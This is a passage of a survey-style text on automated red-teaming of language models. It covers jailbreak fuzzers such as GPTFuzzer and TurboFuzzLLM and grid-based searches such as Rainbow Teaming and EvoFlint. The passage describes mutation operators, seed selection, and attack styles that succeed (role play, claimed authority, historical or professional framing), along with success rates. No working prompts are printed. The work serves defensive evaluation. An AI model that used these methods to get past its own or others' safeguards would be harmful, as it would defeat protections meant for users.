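| Kimi K2 | Mostly about policy, with many more slanted towards conservatives |
| Claude Opus 4.1 with two slanted examples | More slanted questions on both sides |
| Claude Opus 4.1 with web search | Overwhelmingly about policy and neutral |

The instructions may explain the web-search result as much as the search tool does, because the team pointed the model to the websites of the two main American parties. The team's findings on the writer's reasoning effort are inconsistent. They report no meaningful effect in the main text, but in the appendix they report that turning reasoning off produced an almost perfect political balance.

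The spread of topics was fairly even and hardly changed in any version, so an evaluator who counted only topics would have missed all these shifts. If a target model gave balanced answers to GPT-5's neutral policy questions and slanted answers to Grok's more provocative ones, its elicitation rate would depend on which model wrote the test. More scenarios from the same writer would make the rate for that writer's questions more precise, but would not remove the bias from the choice of writer. Anthropic therefore advises users to publish the configuration file with any result from Bloom.

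The model that plays the user can also change the result. Gupta and colleagues tested a model whose system prompt made it increasingly peppy as a conversation went on, using the same scenarios with four different models as the user. When GPT-5 played the user, the peppy model's average score was only about one point higher than an ordinary model's, compared with about six points higher with the other three. Varied scenarios are therefore of limited use if the conversations don't bring out the behaviour.

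Using several scenario-writing models would balance out some of their preferences, but not the ones they share. None of the set-ups in the political experiment produced many questions about cultural issues, so combining their output would still leave those questions underrepresented. An evaluator who wanted more of them would have to ask for them explicitly or write them by hand.

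## Jailbreak fuzzing: GPTFuzzer and its successors

Jailbreak fuzzers use a language model to rewrite known attacks, try each new version on the target model and keep the versions that work. In Bloom, by contrast, a language model writes the scenarios before the target model sees any of them. *GPTFUZZER* (Yu, Lin and colleagues, 2023) adapted the fuzzing method from the software fuzzer AFL. *LLM-Fuzzer* (Yu, Lin and colleagues, 2024), presented at a security conference, revised the fuzzer and ran each experiment five times. The target models in both papers, such as Llama-2-7B-Chat and GPT-3.5, were replaced long ago, so the success rates are of historical interest, but the comparisons between versions of the fuzzer still show what its results depend on.

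### Changing the template and keeping the question

The seeds are 77 jailbreak templates written by people. Each describes a scenario and has a blank for a question, so it can be used with any question. In each round, the fuzzer picks a template and has ChatGPT rewrite it with one of five operators.

| Operator | What changes | What stays |
|---|---|---|
| Generate | The story or scenario | The style |
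| Crossover | Two templates become one | Elements of both |
| Expand | New text appears at the beginning | The original text |
| Shorten | The length | The overall meaning |
| Rephrase | The wording and sentence structure | The overall meaning |

The program then puts a harmful question into the blank and sends the result to the target model. If the oracle detects a jailbreak, the program adds the new template to the pool. Otherwise, it discards the template.

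The operators don't change the question. This avoids much of the trouble in the LEST study, where many mutants lost their harmful intent. But it also means that the tests cover the same subjects however long the fuzzer runs. A defender could also block the prompts by looking for keywords in the unaltered questions, as Yu and colleagues point out.

The oracle is RoBERTa, a small language model that the team trained as a classifier on 7,700 hand-labelled responses from ChatGPT. On questions held out of its training, it was right 96.2% of the time and mistook 2.7% of harmless responses for jailbreaks. These mistakes matter more when the fuzzer works on 100 questions at once, because a template joins the pool if the classifier marks just one response as a jailbreak. If the errors were independent, a template that never worked would have a 1 − 0.973¹⁰⁰ ≈ 94% chance of getting in. The real chance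 is probably lower, because plain refusals are easy to recognise and similar responses tend to be misjudged together, but a place in the pool is still weak evidence that a template works.

### Which template to mutate next

The fuzzer has to divide its queries between templates that have worked well and templates it has rarely tried. Random choice and round robin, which goes through the pool in order, don't use past results, so they select every template about equally often, including those whose mutants never succeed.

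The upper-confidence-bound rule, or UCB, gives each template a score and picks the highest:

score = *r̄* + *c* √(2 ln *N* / (*n* + 1))

Here *r̄* is the template's average reward, *N* is the number of rounds so far, *n* is the number of times the fuzzer has picked this template, and *c* is a constant. The second term is large for templates the fuzzer has rarely picked and shrinks with each pick. Suppose that after 100 rounds, template A has an average reward of 0.6 from 40 picks and template B has 0.3 from five. With *c* = 1, A scores 1.07 and B scores 1.54, so the fuzzer picks B. With *c* = 0.2, the scores are 0.69 and 0.55, so it picks A.

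Repeated reward can concentrate the search on a few lineages, where a lineage is an original template and all its descendants. Yu and colleagues warn that UCB may keep favouring a template that happens to succeed early. Large lineages get picked more often even when the choice is random, as in LEST.

Unequal success rates make the growth more lopsided. Suppose A's and B's lineages each start with one template, and their mutants succeed 60% and 30% of the time, respectively. A's lineage then grows at twice the relative rate of B's, so its size is roughly the square of B's. By the time B's lineage has 10 members, A's has about 100, or 91% of the pool. A rule that also picks high scorers more often would widen the gap.

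GPTFuzzer introduces its own tree search, MCTS-Explore, to choose which template to mutate. The 77 original templates sit just below the root, and each successful mutant sits below its parent. Starting from the root, the search repeatedly moves to the child with the best score. An ordinary tree search continues until it reaches a template with no children, so it can never pick a template again once that template has produced a successful mutant. MCTS-Explore stops early with probability *p* at each step, so it can also pick templates that already have children.

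It also reduces the reward for long lineages. If a mutant succeeds on a share *R* of the questions and the path to its parent contains *L* nodes, counting the root, every node on the path receives:

reward = max(*R* − α*L*, β)

In the 2024 experiments, *p* and α were 0.1 and β was 0.2. A mutant that succeeds on 60% of the questions earns 0.6 − 0.2 = 0.4 if its parent is an original template, but the minimum of 0.2 if the path has four or more nodes. A mutant that succeeds on one question out of 100 also earns 0.2. Rewards deep in the tree therefore don't distinguish a strong template from one kept because of a classifier error.

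### What the selection rules and operators contributed

Yu and colleagues compared the selection rules on Llama-2-7B-Chat, using 100 questions that none of the 77 original templates could get it to answer. Each run was limited to 50,000 queries, and each new template takes 100, so a run could test only 500 new templates, or fewer than seven for each original. The table gives the share of questions on which the best template succeeded and the share on which at least one of the best five did.

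| Selection rule | Best template | Best five |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 34.3% | 55.5% |
| Round robin | 29.2% | 56.6% |
| UCB | 53.8% | 81.7% |
| Ordinary tree search | 50.2% | 78.4% |
| MCTS-Explore | 57.8% | 85.0% |

Using past rewards clearly helped, since all three rules that did so beat the other two by more than 15 points. The advantage of MCTS-Explore over UCB is less certain because it is only three or four points, about the same as the standard deviation of MCTS-Explore's results across the five runs.

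The team attributes that advantage to a better balance between trying new branches and exploiting successful ones, and supports this with drawings of the family trees. Random choice and round robin produced fairly balanced trees, UCB produced a very lopsided one, and MCTS-Explore's was in between. But the most balanced trees came from the rules with the lowest success rates, so an even spread of ancestors was not enough to find strong templates.

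A family tree is also only a rough guide to variety, because two mutants of the same parent may contain quite different stories and mutants of different parents may be similar. The tree search records a crossover under only one of its two parents.

To test the operators, the team ran the fuzzer with only one operator at a time in 2023 and left out one at a time in 2024. The two papers used different questions, so the figures are best compared within each column.

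| Operator | Best template using only this one | Best template without this one |
|---|---|---|
| Generate | 37% | 54.4% |
| Crossover | 47% | 52.4% |
| Expand | 39% | 51.4% |
| Shorten | 23% | 55.3% |
| Rephrase | 32% | 55.6% |
| All five in use | 60% | 57.8% |

No single operator did as well as all five together, but removing any one of them lowered performance by at most about six points. The operators can therefore largely replace each other, at least for finding strong attacks. Crossover and Expand, which bring in material from outside the template, contributed most, while Shorten and Rephrase, which are meant to preserve the template's meaning, contributed least.

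Another comparison in the 2023 paper suggests that rewording alone achieves little. Using an earlier method called Masterkey, the team had ChatGPT rewrite the best human-written template five times, without feedback from the target models. The rewrites performed about as well as human-written templates and far worse than the templates GPTFuzzer had selected.

### How much depends on the seeds

Yu and colleagues also started the fuzzer from different subsets of the 77 templates. One test used 46 questions on which every human-written template had failed against Llama-2-7B-Chat, with up to 500 queries per question. In another, the fuzzer had 50,000 queries to find templates that worked across 100 questions.

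| Starting templates | Number | Hard questions answered | Average queries | Best template | Best five |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 77 | 43 of 46 | 178 | 60% | 87% |
| Worked on at least one question | 30 | 45 of 46 | 106 | 47% | 90% |
| Five most successful | 5 | 46 of 46 | 22 | 57% | 96% |
| Never worked | 47 | 21 of 46 | 359 | 53% | 93% |

Good seeds made a large difference when the budget was small. Starting from the five most successful templates, the fuzzer succeeded on every question, with an average of 22 queries per question. With the larger budget, the choice of seeds hardly mattered. Templates that had never worked produced a slightly weaker best template than the full set did, but a slightly stronger best five, and differences this small could be chance.

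On Vicuna-7B, a weaker open model, only one of the 77 templates had failed on every question, so the fuzzer started from that template alone. The five best templates it produced still succeeded on more than 65% of the questions. An evaluator could not have known from the success rate that all five descended from one text.

Yu and colleagues think failed templates can still be useful seeds because they contain basic jailbreaking techniques that mutation can strengthen. The search therefore depends much more on which techniques its seeds contain than on whether they already work. The team acknowledges that its mutants often share expressions and structures, and that finding new attack patterns remains very difficult.

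In the 2024 paper, none of the original templates worked on any of the 100 questions. With up to 500 queries per question, the fuzzer found a working template for about 97 of them on GPT-3.5 and 90 on Llama-2-7B-Chat, using five or six cents' worth of tokens for each. This shows that the target models' defences didn't extend to variations of known attacks, but it is much weaker evidence about other kinds of attack.

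### TurboFuzzLLM

*TURBOFUZZLLM* (Goel, Wu and colleagues, 2025) reports three problems from an attempt to use GPTFuzzer at Amazon Web Services. GPTFuzzer's mutation operators didn't produce some simple techniques that other researchers had shown to work. Different templates often succeeded on the same questions, leaving the harder ones unanswered. The fuzzer also wasted queries by trying every template on every question.

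The team added five operators to the original five. Two insert fixed text that makes a refusal less likely, and a third has a language model add to the end of a template. The other two show the language model examples of successful mutants and have it change another template in a similar way. New selection rules learn which templates do well and which operators work well for each lineage. The fuzzer stops testing a template if it fails on the first 10% of the questions, and drops each question from the search once any template has succeeded on it.

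Goel and colleagues removed these additions in turn and ran the fuzzer on GPT-4o with 200 questions and 4,000 queries. For a fair comparison, they gave GPTFuzzer the same language model and judge, and the rule that drops answered questions.

| Version | Questions answered | Queries per answered question | Successful templates |
|---|---|---|---|
| TurboFuzzLLM | 98% | 20 | 38 |
| Without the new selection rules | 76% | 26 | 20 |
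| Without the new operators | 54% | 37 | 17 |
| Without the efficiency measures | 42% | 48 | 7 |
| GPTFuzzer | 28% | 73 | 8 |
| GPTFuzzer with 20,000 queries | 69% | 144 | 22 |

Abandoning weak templates early mattered most. When only that rule was removed, the share of questions answered fell to 31%, because the fuzzer tested far fewer templates within its budget. Among the operators, the largest drops came from removing one that imitates a successful mutant (to 61%) and one that inserts fixed text (to 69%).

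The main goal of both GPTFuzzer and TurboFuzzLLM was to produce successful jailbreaks, and neither team's main results directly measure how much the templates differ. Goel and colleagues count successful templates, but two near-copies count as two. Dropping questions once they have been answered does encourage some variety, because a new template has to succeed on a question where all the earlier ones failed. However, the new template may just use a slightly stronger form of the same technique.

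The team's test on 100 new questions hints at how much the templates overlap. Against GPT-4o, the best template succeeded on 69% of the questions, the best five on 92%, and the whole set on 97%. If the whole set was the 38 templates from the table, the other 33 added only five questions. This doesn't prove that those 33 were redundant, since only eight questions remained, but it does show that a handful of templates can account for nearly all of a high success rate.

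The operators that imitate successful mutants could also reduce variety. One of them picks an example from the ten most successful mutants in the whole pool and applies the same kind of change to another template. If it works as intended, features of the most successful lineage spread to the others. The texts may then become more alike even though the family tree still shows many separate lineages.

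Goel and colleagues trained Gemma 7B, a small open model, to give safe answers to 1,171 prompts that had previously succeeded against it. TurboFuzzLLM then succeeded against the trained model on 26% of the questions, down from 100%. The new mutants may have resembled the old ones closely enough for the training to carry over. But the training prompts contained the same questions as the test, so the model may instead have learned to refuse those questions.

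### Does a language model escape the limits of fixed rules?

Yu and colleagues mutate templates with a language model, which can write something new each time, whereas a synonym operator can only choose from its list of synonyms. They ran the model at a temperature of 1.0, so it sampled each word instead of always taking the most probable one. They argue that this greatly increases the variety of the mutants, because the same operator can turn one template into many different texts.

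TurboFuzzLLM's results give reason to doubt that a language model explores freely when it mutates templates. Removing one operator that inserts the same fixed text into templates lowered performance by 29 points, even with all the operators that use a language model still in place. Although a language model can write almost anything, it evidently did not find a good substitute for this simple, published technique within a few thousand queries.

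Language models also tend to repeat themselves. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, had each of 25 models respond 50 times to each of 100 open-ended requests, also at a temperature of 1.0. They compared the embeddings of the responses and found an average similarity above 0.8 in 79% of cases. Responses from different models to the same request had average similarities of 0.71 to 0.82. Two models produced identical mottos for a social media page.

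*How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) argues that these figures exaggerate the problem. Jiang and colleagues compared them only with the similarity of responses to unrelated requests, which is usually between 0.1 and 0.2. Any two sensible answers to the same request will be more similar than that. Schaeffer and colleagues therefore measured pairs of responses that answered the same request with different ideas. The median similarity of these pairs was 0.70 to 0.72, and 20–32% of them exceeded 0.8.

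The Vendi Score of a set of mutants can be far lower than the number of different ideas in the set. If 50 responses to a request all had a pairwise similarity of 0.8, the score would be about 3.5. If they expressed 50 different ideas and had a pairwise similarity of 0.72, the score would still be only about 5.2. An evaluator who read the score as a number of ideas would conclude in both cases that the model had repeated itself badly.

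Some repetition remains after this correction. The pairs in the original study exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often as pairs with different ideas. Schaeffer and colleagues also checked the content directly by having a language model label what time was compared to in each of 750 metaphors from 15 models. Of these, 80.5% compared time to a river. Among the 617 responses that offered only one metaphor, the effective number of comparisons, calculated from the entropy of their shares, was 1.86. Time was one of the least varied of the 12 topics they tried. People have also long compared time to a river, and nobody has yet measured how varied their answers to the same requests would be.

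Changing the instructions helps, but perhaps less than the embeddings suggest. Schaeffer and colleagues tried five rewordings of the request, such as asking the model to avoid the most obvious metaphor. The effective rank of the responses, an embedding-based measure of variety, rose from 44 to 120 with the most successful rewording. The effective number of ideas rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, which could easily be chance. This count is also uncertain because the labelling model couldn't assign a single idea to many of the reworded responses.

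Both studies concern ordinary requests, whereas a mutation operator gives the language model a seed, so different seeds should lead to different mutants even if the model strongly favours certain outputs. The findings apply most directly when the fuzzer repeatedly uses the same operator on the same template, as a search that favours a few successful templates will do. Adding a second language model may help less than an evaluator would expect if both models tend to produce the same ideas.

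Before a long run, an evaluator can check whether a mutation operator produces varied results by applying it to one template 50 times and sorting the outputs by jailbreak technique. If 40 of the 50 use the same technique, the operator needs different instructions or seeds.

### Redundant seeds in software fuzzing

Software fuzzers also collect seeds that add little. A saved seed becomes redundant when a later one covers the same code and more. *RandSet* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) looks for small subsets of the saved seeds that still cover every feature the whole collection covers. On two sets of programs, these subsets contained on average 4.0% and 6.0% of the seeds.

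Those percentages depend on what counts as a feature. The team used frontier nodes, which are executed blocks of code that can lead to an unexecuted block. A subset that had to cover every step between blocks would need at least as many seeds.

Ordinary fuzzers can draw on many of their seeds. AFL++, a successor to AFL, has its own routine for choosing from a reduced set, but in one-hour runs it used that routine in only 1.6% of rounds on one set of programs and 10.2% on the other, and chose from the whole collection the rest of the time. It therefore spreads its choices over many redundant seeds, whereas a jailbreak fuzzer that follows reward too closely may neglect most of its pool.

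RandSet puts the seeds in random order, goes through them once, and keeps each seed that covers a new feature. The same procedure could work for jailbreak templates, with the questions they succeed on as the features. Suppose template A succeeds on questions 1, 2 and 3, template B on 3 and 4, and template C on 1 and 4. In the order A, B, C, the procedure keeps A and B. In the order C, A, B, it keeps C and A. Both pairs cover all four questions, and repeating the procedure with a new random order each time gives all three templates a chance to be mutated.

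Without the random order, the procedure would return the same subset until the collection changed, and the fuzzer would keep mutating the same few seeds. With RandSet, AFL++ covered 16.6% more code on one set of programs and 3.6% more on the other.

The choice of features would matter even more for jailbreak templates. If the only features are the questions a template succeeds on, two templates that use the same technique on different questions both appear necessary, and two that use different techniques on the same questions appear redundant. To preserve a variety of attacks, the evaluator also has to describe each template by its technique.

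## A grid that keeps different attacks: Rainbow Teaming

A fuzzer that describes each attack by its technique can reserve a place for every technique, so that one strong technique can't crowd out the rest. Quality-diversity search uses this idea to look for many good, different solutions instead of a single best one. *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites* (Mouret and Clune, 2015) describes a simple version called MAP-Elites. An engineer might use it to find the fastest robot of every height and weight. If all the robots competed on speed alone, the search would drop the slower kinds before it had found the fastest version of each.

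### How MAP-Elites works

1. The user chooses a score to maximise and a few features that describe each candidate. For a robot, the score might be speed and the features height and weight.
2. The user divides each feature into intervals or categories. Together these form a grid of cells, which serves as the archive.
3. The program creates some random candidates, finds the score and features of each, and puts each one in its cell. If two belong in the same cell, it keeps the one with the higher score.
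4. It picks a filled cell at random and mutates the candidate there.
5. It finds the mutant's score and features. The mutant may belong in a different cell from its parent.
6. If that cell is empty or the mutant beats the occupant, the program stores the mutant there. Otherwise it discards the mutant. It then returns to step 4 until the budget runs out.

A small example uses the reading-club assistant from earlier, which must not give away the plots of novels. The rows of the grid are three kinds of secret and the columns are three styles of request. The score is the percentage of attempts in which the assistant reveals the secret. Suppose the search starts with four prompts:

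| Secret | Role play | Claimed authority | Misspelling |
|---|---|---|---|
| The ending | 80 | – | 30 |
| The culprit | 70 | – | – |
| A character's death | – | 20 | – |

The program then makes three mutants:

- It mutates the prompt that scores 80 and gets another role-play prompt about the ending, which scores 75. The cell already holds a better prompt, so the program discards the mutant.
- It mutates the prompt that scores 20 and gets one that claims authority and asks about the ending. This scores only 45, but its cell is empty, so the program stores it.
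- It mutates the prompt that scores 45 and gets a stronger version of the same kind, which scores 90 and replaces its parent.

The archive now looks like this:

| Secret | Role play | Claimed authority | Misspelling |
|---|---|---|---|
| The ending | 80 | 90 | 30 |
| The culprit | 70 | – | – |
| A character's death | – | 20 | – |

By contrast, a search that keeps the three highest-scoring prompts of any kind starts by dropping the prompt that scores 20. The mutant that scores 75 then replaces the prompt that scores 30, which leaves three prompts that all use role play. The prompt that scores 90 descends from the one that scores 20, so this search can't reach it through that lineage.

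The weak prompt showed that claimed authority sometimes works, and it also led to the best prompt in the grid. The numbers are invented, and many weak prompts never lead to better ones, but Mouret and Clune found signs of the same effect in real searches. They evolved small neural networks to recognise patterns and arranged them in a grid by connection cost and modularity. Most of the stored networks had parents in nearby cells, but the four full lineages they traced passed through many different regions of the grid.

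Across 20 runs, MAP-Elites filled more cells than an ordinary evolutionary algorithm and also found a better single network. The authors called the paper a preliminary draft and planned to redo the experiments. They also pointed out that a cell may be empty either because no candidate can have that combination of features or because the search failed to find one.

### From robots to prompts

*Rainbow Teaming* (Samvelyan, Raparthy and colleagues, 2024) adapts MAP-Elites to red-teaming. The main version has ten risk categories, such as fraud and self-harm, and ten attack styles, such as role play, slang and emotional manipulation, so a full archive holds 100 prompts. A language model writes the first prompts from the list of risks, so the search needs no existing seeds.

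Rainbow Teaming differs from basic MAP-Elites in three ways. First, it mutates prompts towards a chosen cell. It picks a parent prompt at random and then a target cell, favouring cells where the current prompt is weak. Llama 2 70B rewrites the parent to fit the target cell's risk category, then its style. An attack that works for one kind of crime may need only small changes to work for another.

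The program also discards any mutant whose wording is too close to its parent's, using a BLEU threshold of 0.6. This filter removes about 24% of mutants.

Finally, a judge model compares the target model's responses to the new prompt and the one it would replace, and picks the more harmful response. The program repeats the comparison with the order of the responses swapped and takes a majority vote. Samvelyan and colleagues also tried replacing a prompt whenever Llama Guard, a safety classifier, gave the new response a higher probability of being unsafe. That version did better according to Llama Guard but worse according to GPT-4, so the search was probably exploiting the classifier's mistakes. It also nearly stopped updating the archive once the probabilities approached 1, whereas the judge model could still find improvements.

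Choosing the cell before mutating a prompt avoids having to classify each mutant, but the label then records only what the mutator was told to do. If the mutator writes plain English when asked for slang, the prompt is still stored in the slang cell. Golsefid measured severity after generation to avoid this problem. The evaluation partly checks the risk label, because Llama Guard counts an attack as successful only if the response violates the assigned category. The style label has no similar check.

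### What the grid found

After 2,000 iterations, GPT-4 judged that about 92% of the archived prompts succeeded against Llama 2-chat 7B and Llama 3-Instruct 8B, and about 98% against Mistral 7B and Vicuna 7B. These are small models from 2023 and 2024, so the rates are weak evidence about current models. The rates also exclude mutants that the search tried but did not keep in the archive.

The classifiers seem reasonable for this task. Four of the researchers labelled 100 responses and judged 70% of the attacks successful, compared with 66% for GPT-4 and 77% for Llama Guard. In a separate cybersecurity experiment, the automated judge was less reliable. It marked every archived prompt as a success, but human experts confirmed only 80–94%, depending on the target model.

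The full method did better than two simpler versions, one that wrote new prompts from scratch each time and one that mutated prompts only within their own cells. This suggests that moving attacks between categories helps. Building on earlier questions also helped in a harmless setting, where the search looked for trivia questions that a small model got wrong. It filled 97% of the cells in a grid of topic, question word and length, compared with 90% when starting from scratch, and the questions were more varied in wording. Starting from scratch left gaps mainly among short questions.

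The team also compared Rainbow Teaming with PAIR, in which an attacker model repeatedly revises a prompt aimed at one behaviour. Both methods used the same language model to write attacks for 100 harmful behaviours from JailbreakBench.

| Measure | PAIR | Rainbow Teaming |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts generated | 2,000 | 1,000 |
| Behaviours elicited, according to Llama Guard | 11 | 41 |
| Behaviours elicited, according to JailbreakBench's classifier | 1 | 7 |
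| Self-BLEU | 0.74 | 0.51 |

Rainbow Teaming did better than PAIR on every measure, but it covered either 41 behaviours or 7, depending on the classifier. PAIR's higher Self-BLEU may be partly due to its larger set of prompts.

### A full grid can still repeat itself

The strongest evidence about variety comes from switching off the similarity filter.

| Measure | With filter | Without filter |
|---|---|---|
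| Attack success rate | 92% | 99% |
| Self-BLEU | 0.42 | 0.79 |
| Compression ratio | 3.10 | 6.35 |

The compression ratio is how many times smaller a standard compression program makes the text, and it is higher for repetitive text. Without the filter, the archive contained much more repetition and was slightly more successful. Samvelyan and colleagues explain that the categories overlap, so the search can reuse a highly effective prompt in several cells. Counting filled cells would not reveal this repetition, since any full grid has 100 categories with one prompt each and therefore perfect evenness.

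The filter compares a mutant only with its parent, so two mutants of the same parent can both pass and still closely resemble each other. Like Self-BLEU, it also measures only wording.

Two prompts that look unrelated may also exploit the same weakness. If a target model complies with almost anything inside a story, prompts that exploit that weakness can fill all ten cells in the role-play column. They may fill cells in other columns too, since hypothetical questions and historical scenarios also move a request out of the present situation. Some other styles on the list are even closer to each other, such as slang and uncommon dialects, which have separate entries.

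The opposite error is also possible. Two role-play prompts about fraud may work for different reasons, but they belong in the same cell, so the program keeps only the one with the more harmful response. The grid also has no place for a style its designers left out, such as translation into another language or gradual persuasion over a long conversation. Samvelyan and colleagues acknowledge that the features are fixed in advance and that the size of the grid limits the number of prompts. They suggest adding categories, storing several prompts in each cell, or finding the features automatically.

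Rainbow Teaming includes a training experiment that gives some idea of what one archive can miss. The researchers built 15 archives against Llama 2-chat 7B and trained the model to refuse the 1,200 prompts in 12 of them. Success on the other three archives fell from 92% to 0.3%. But when they ran a new search against the trained model with the same method, it succeeded on 39% of the archive, so the training prompts had not covered every weakness that this kind of search could find. Training may have introduced some of those weaknesses, and a search that adapts to its target has an advantage over a fixed list of prompts.

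### PersonaTeaming: changing who asks

*Persona Teaming* (Deng, Kim and colleagues, 2025) adds personas to RainbowPlus, a successor to Rainbow Teaming that also uses risk categories and attack styles. The mutator rewrites each prompt as a particular person might phrase it. Some personas are expert red-teamers with a stated motive and set of skills, and others are ordinary users with a job, family and routine. The evaluator can supply one persona or have a language model generate a new one for each prompt. The model then rates how well the new persona and the current one suit the prompt, and the program keeps the new one if its rating is at least as high.

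The 2025 experiments used GPT-4o as the target. *PersonaTeaming* (Deng, Jha and colleagues, 2026) extended them to six models, including GPT-4o. The table gives the attack success rate followed by the diversity score, which is 1 minus a Self-BLEU based on single words, so a higher score means more variety.

| Version | GPT-4o | Average of six models |
|---|---|---|
| RainbowPlus alone | 11%, 0.61 | 15%, 0.59 |
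| Historical revisionist | 28%, 0.51 | 26%, 0.58 |
| Political strategist | 18%, 0.49 | 21%, 0.55 |
| Stay-at-home mother | 13%, 0.60 | 14%, 0.57 |
| Yoga instructor | 13%, 0.54 | 13%, 0.63 |
| Generated experts | 23%, 0.62 | 22%, 0.63 |
| Generated users | 15%, 0.67 | 16%, 0.67 |

These success rates are much lower than Rainbow Teaming's partly because they cover every attempted attack, including those never added to an archive.

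A single expert persona raised the success rate but made the wording less varied, because every prompt picked up its vocabulary. Generated experts achieved most of the increase in success without reducing the variety. Generated users gave the most varied wording, with little or no increase in success. Deng and colleagues suggest that motives and goals make attacks more effective, while details of daily life make them more varied. The averages fit this explanation, but the experiment didn't change the two kinds of detail separately.

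The vocabulary of the successful attacks suggests that different personas can still exploit the same weakness, and much of their success may have come from the historical setting. The 2025 study lists the ten terms that best distinguished successful prompts from failed ones in several versions of the method. For RainbowPlus alone, six of the ten were about the past, such as "historical" and "era". Six were also about the past for the stay-at-home mother, a persona with no obvious connection to history. The most successful persona, the historical revisionist, also moved requests into earlier periods, and Deng and colleagues note that this matches a style already in the grid.

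Evaluators who use personas don't have to list every tone, motive and setting beforehand, but they can't see as clearly what is missing. In a grid, an empty cell for misspelled requests about fraud is easy to see, but there is no complete list of people to check a set of personas against. Language models can also produce stereotypes, as Deng and colleagues acknowledge. One of the 11 industry practitioners who tried the 2026 tool said that most of its prompts sounded like an outsider describing a group.

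Writing more personas didn't clearly help those practitioners either. People who edited the generated prompts more had more successful attacks (a correlation of 0.79), while those who wrote more personas had fewer (−0.68). But there were few participants, and because the session was limited, time spent on one activity may have left less for the other.

### EvoFlint: distance instead of a list of styles

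Qiao, Jadhav and colleagues (2026), in *EvoFlint*, keep the risk categories but remove the list of styles, arguing that the styles of attacks that unfold over a whole conversation don't divide neatly into categories. Their system evolves plans for conversations, each with several phases, a goal for each phase and a limit on its length. A language model turns a plan into a conversation with the target. It can also revise a plan after reading where the conversation failed, combine two plans or invent a new one.

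Each risk category can hold up to 15 plans. The program embeds a short description of every plan and gives each plan two ratings:

- Novelty is the average distance from the plan's description to those of its nearest neighbours in the same category.
- Local competition ranks the plan against those neighbours by how often it succeeds and by the most severe response it has produced.

The program adds a new plan to the category unless an existing one beats it on these two ratings taken together. If the category is then over its limit, the program removes the plan with the worst combined rank. A moderately successful plan can therefore survive if it is unlike the others, but another near-copy of a successful plan probably can't. The method comes from Lehman and Stanley's earlier work, which also inspired MAP-Elites.

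EvoFlint succeeded on a larger share of 159 HarmBench behaviours than X-Teaming, the strongest of six other methods.

| Target model | X-Teaming | EvoFlint |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 62.3% | 98.7% |
| Qwen3-32B | 76.1% | 94.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 17.4% | 59.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 20.2% | 35.8% |

X-Teaming had finished only 94 of the 159 behaviours for Claude Sonnet 4.6, and GPT-4o was the only judge. Qiao and colleagues also don't report a diversity score, which is a larger problem for assessing variety. They ask whether the conversations are diverse in wording and structure, but answer by describing the archive, which held 39 plans for GPT-4o after five generations. They also didn't run the system without the novelty rating, so the higher success rates could come mostly from the conversation plans, the revisions or a shared memory of what had worked, rather than novelty.

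As described earlier, embedding distance may reflect a plan's subject more than how it works. Two plans set in different workplaces could be far apart even if both rely on making a harmful request look like routine professional work. Novelty also applies only within a risk category, so the same idea can take a place in all six. Qiao and colleagues describe six plans, one from each category, and at least three present the request as ordinary professional work.

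The results are easiest to interpret along the axis that the team kept. Claude Sonnet 4.6 resisted every attack in the chemical and biological category but failed on 91% of the behaviours involving cyber intrusion, so a developer can see where to improve the model's defences. The team can't summarise the continuous part of the archive by style in the same way, because nobody has named the regions of the embedding space.

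### Evolving labels instead of text

*Quality-Diversity Evolution for Discovering Diverse Vulnerabilities in LLM Safety* (Mitra, 2026) makes the attacks more structured. The search evolves a set of labels, and a program assembles the prompt from templates. One label gives the main strategy, such as role play or a hypothetical question, and another gives the text encoding. The grid has 216 cells, one for each combination of six strategies, six encodings and six ranges of prompt length.

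This solves the labelling problem in Rainbow Teaming. The program builds the prompt from its labels, so a prompt labelled as role play uses the role-play template. A safety team can also read an attack directly from its labels. However, the search can only recombine what is already in the templates, so it can't discover a new strategy or a subtle variation that a language model might have written.

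The search filled 36 of the 216 cells, or 16.7%. This doesn't necessarily mean it searched poorly, because many cells are impossible to fill if the strategy and encoding largely determine a prompt's length. There are also only 36 pairs of strategy and encoding, few enough to test without evolution. A run of 30 generations with 30 candidates each allows 900 tests, or 25 of every pair. Mouret and Clune note that MAP-Elites is unnecessary when a program can move directly through the features, since it could try every combination. Evolution would be more useful here if the templates had many more parts.

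The results are limited. All the prompts contained the same vague placeholder instead of a specific harmful request, and the oracle mainly checked for phrases typical of a refusal. It misclassified about 12% of a sample of 50 responses. The targets included older models such as GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. For Claude, every strategy reached the same middle score of 0.4, so the scores could not guide the search. Mitra found that different strategies did best on different models. With this oracle, those differences are useful for deciding where to look more closely, but they don't measure how much harm each model would have caused.

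### Choosing what should count as different

The four methods use different rules to keep attacks apart, and each makes some kinds of repetition hard to see.

| Method | What separates attacks | Main gain | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rainbow Teaming | Fixed risks and styles | Weak and missing categories are visible | Nothing outside the lists, and one prompt per cell |
| PersonaTeaming | Personas added to risks and styles | New motives and settings | No clear view of which people are missing |
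| EvoFlint | Fixed risks, then embedding distance | Several plans per risk without a list of styles | Gaps in style have no names |
| Mitra's study | Strategy, encoding and length | Labels that match the prompts | Only combinations of existing templates |

An evaluator could use a grid to guarantee a minimum of coverage and also keep several mutually distant prompts in each cell. But greater distance wouldn't show that the prompts exploit different weaknesses. To find that out, the evaluator has to change the attacks and test them again. If a role-play prompt still works after someone removes the role play, the attack doesn't depend on it and the prompt's label is misleading. If removing the historical setting stops prompts in five different columns from working, those prompts probably exploit the same weakness.

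The evaluator could also train a copy of the target model to refuse the attacks in one column, then test it on the others, though this takes more compute. If attack success falls only in the trained column, the other styles probably exploit a different weakness. If it falls in every column, the styles may share a weakness, or the model may have become more likely to refuse anything that looks suspicious. Testing the model on harmless requests in the same styles would help distinguish these explanations.

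## What selection for success does to variety: two experiments

A search that keeps whatever works may lose variety as it goes on, but studies of jailbreak fuzzers mostly report how many attacks succeeded. Two studies from 2026 also measured variety during the search. In one, a program evolves prompts from seeds. In the other, an attacker model is trained by reinforcement learning, which makes it more likely to write attacks like those that earned a reward. The second study is a useful comparison because its attacker doesn't mutate seeds.

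### Species instead of a grid

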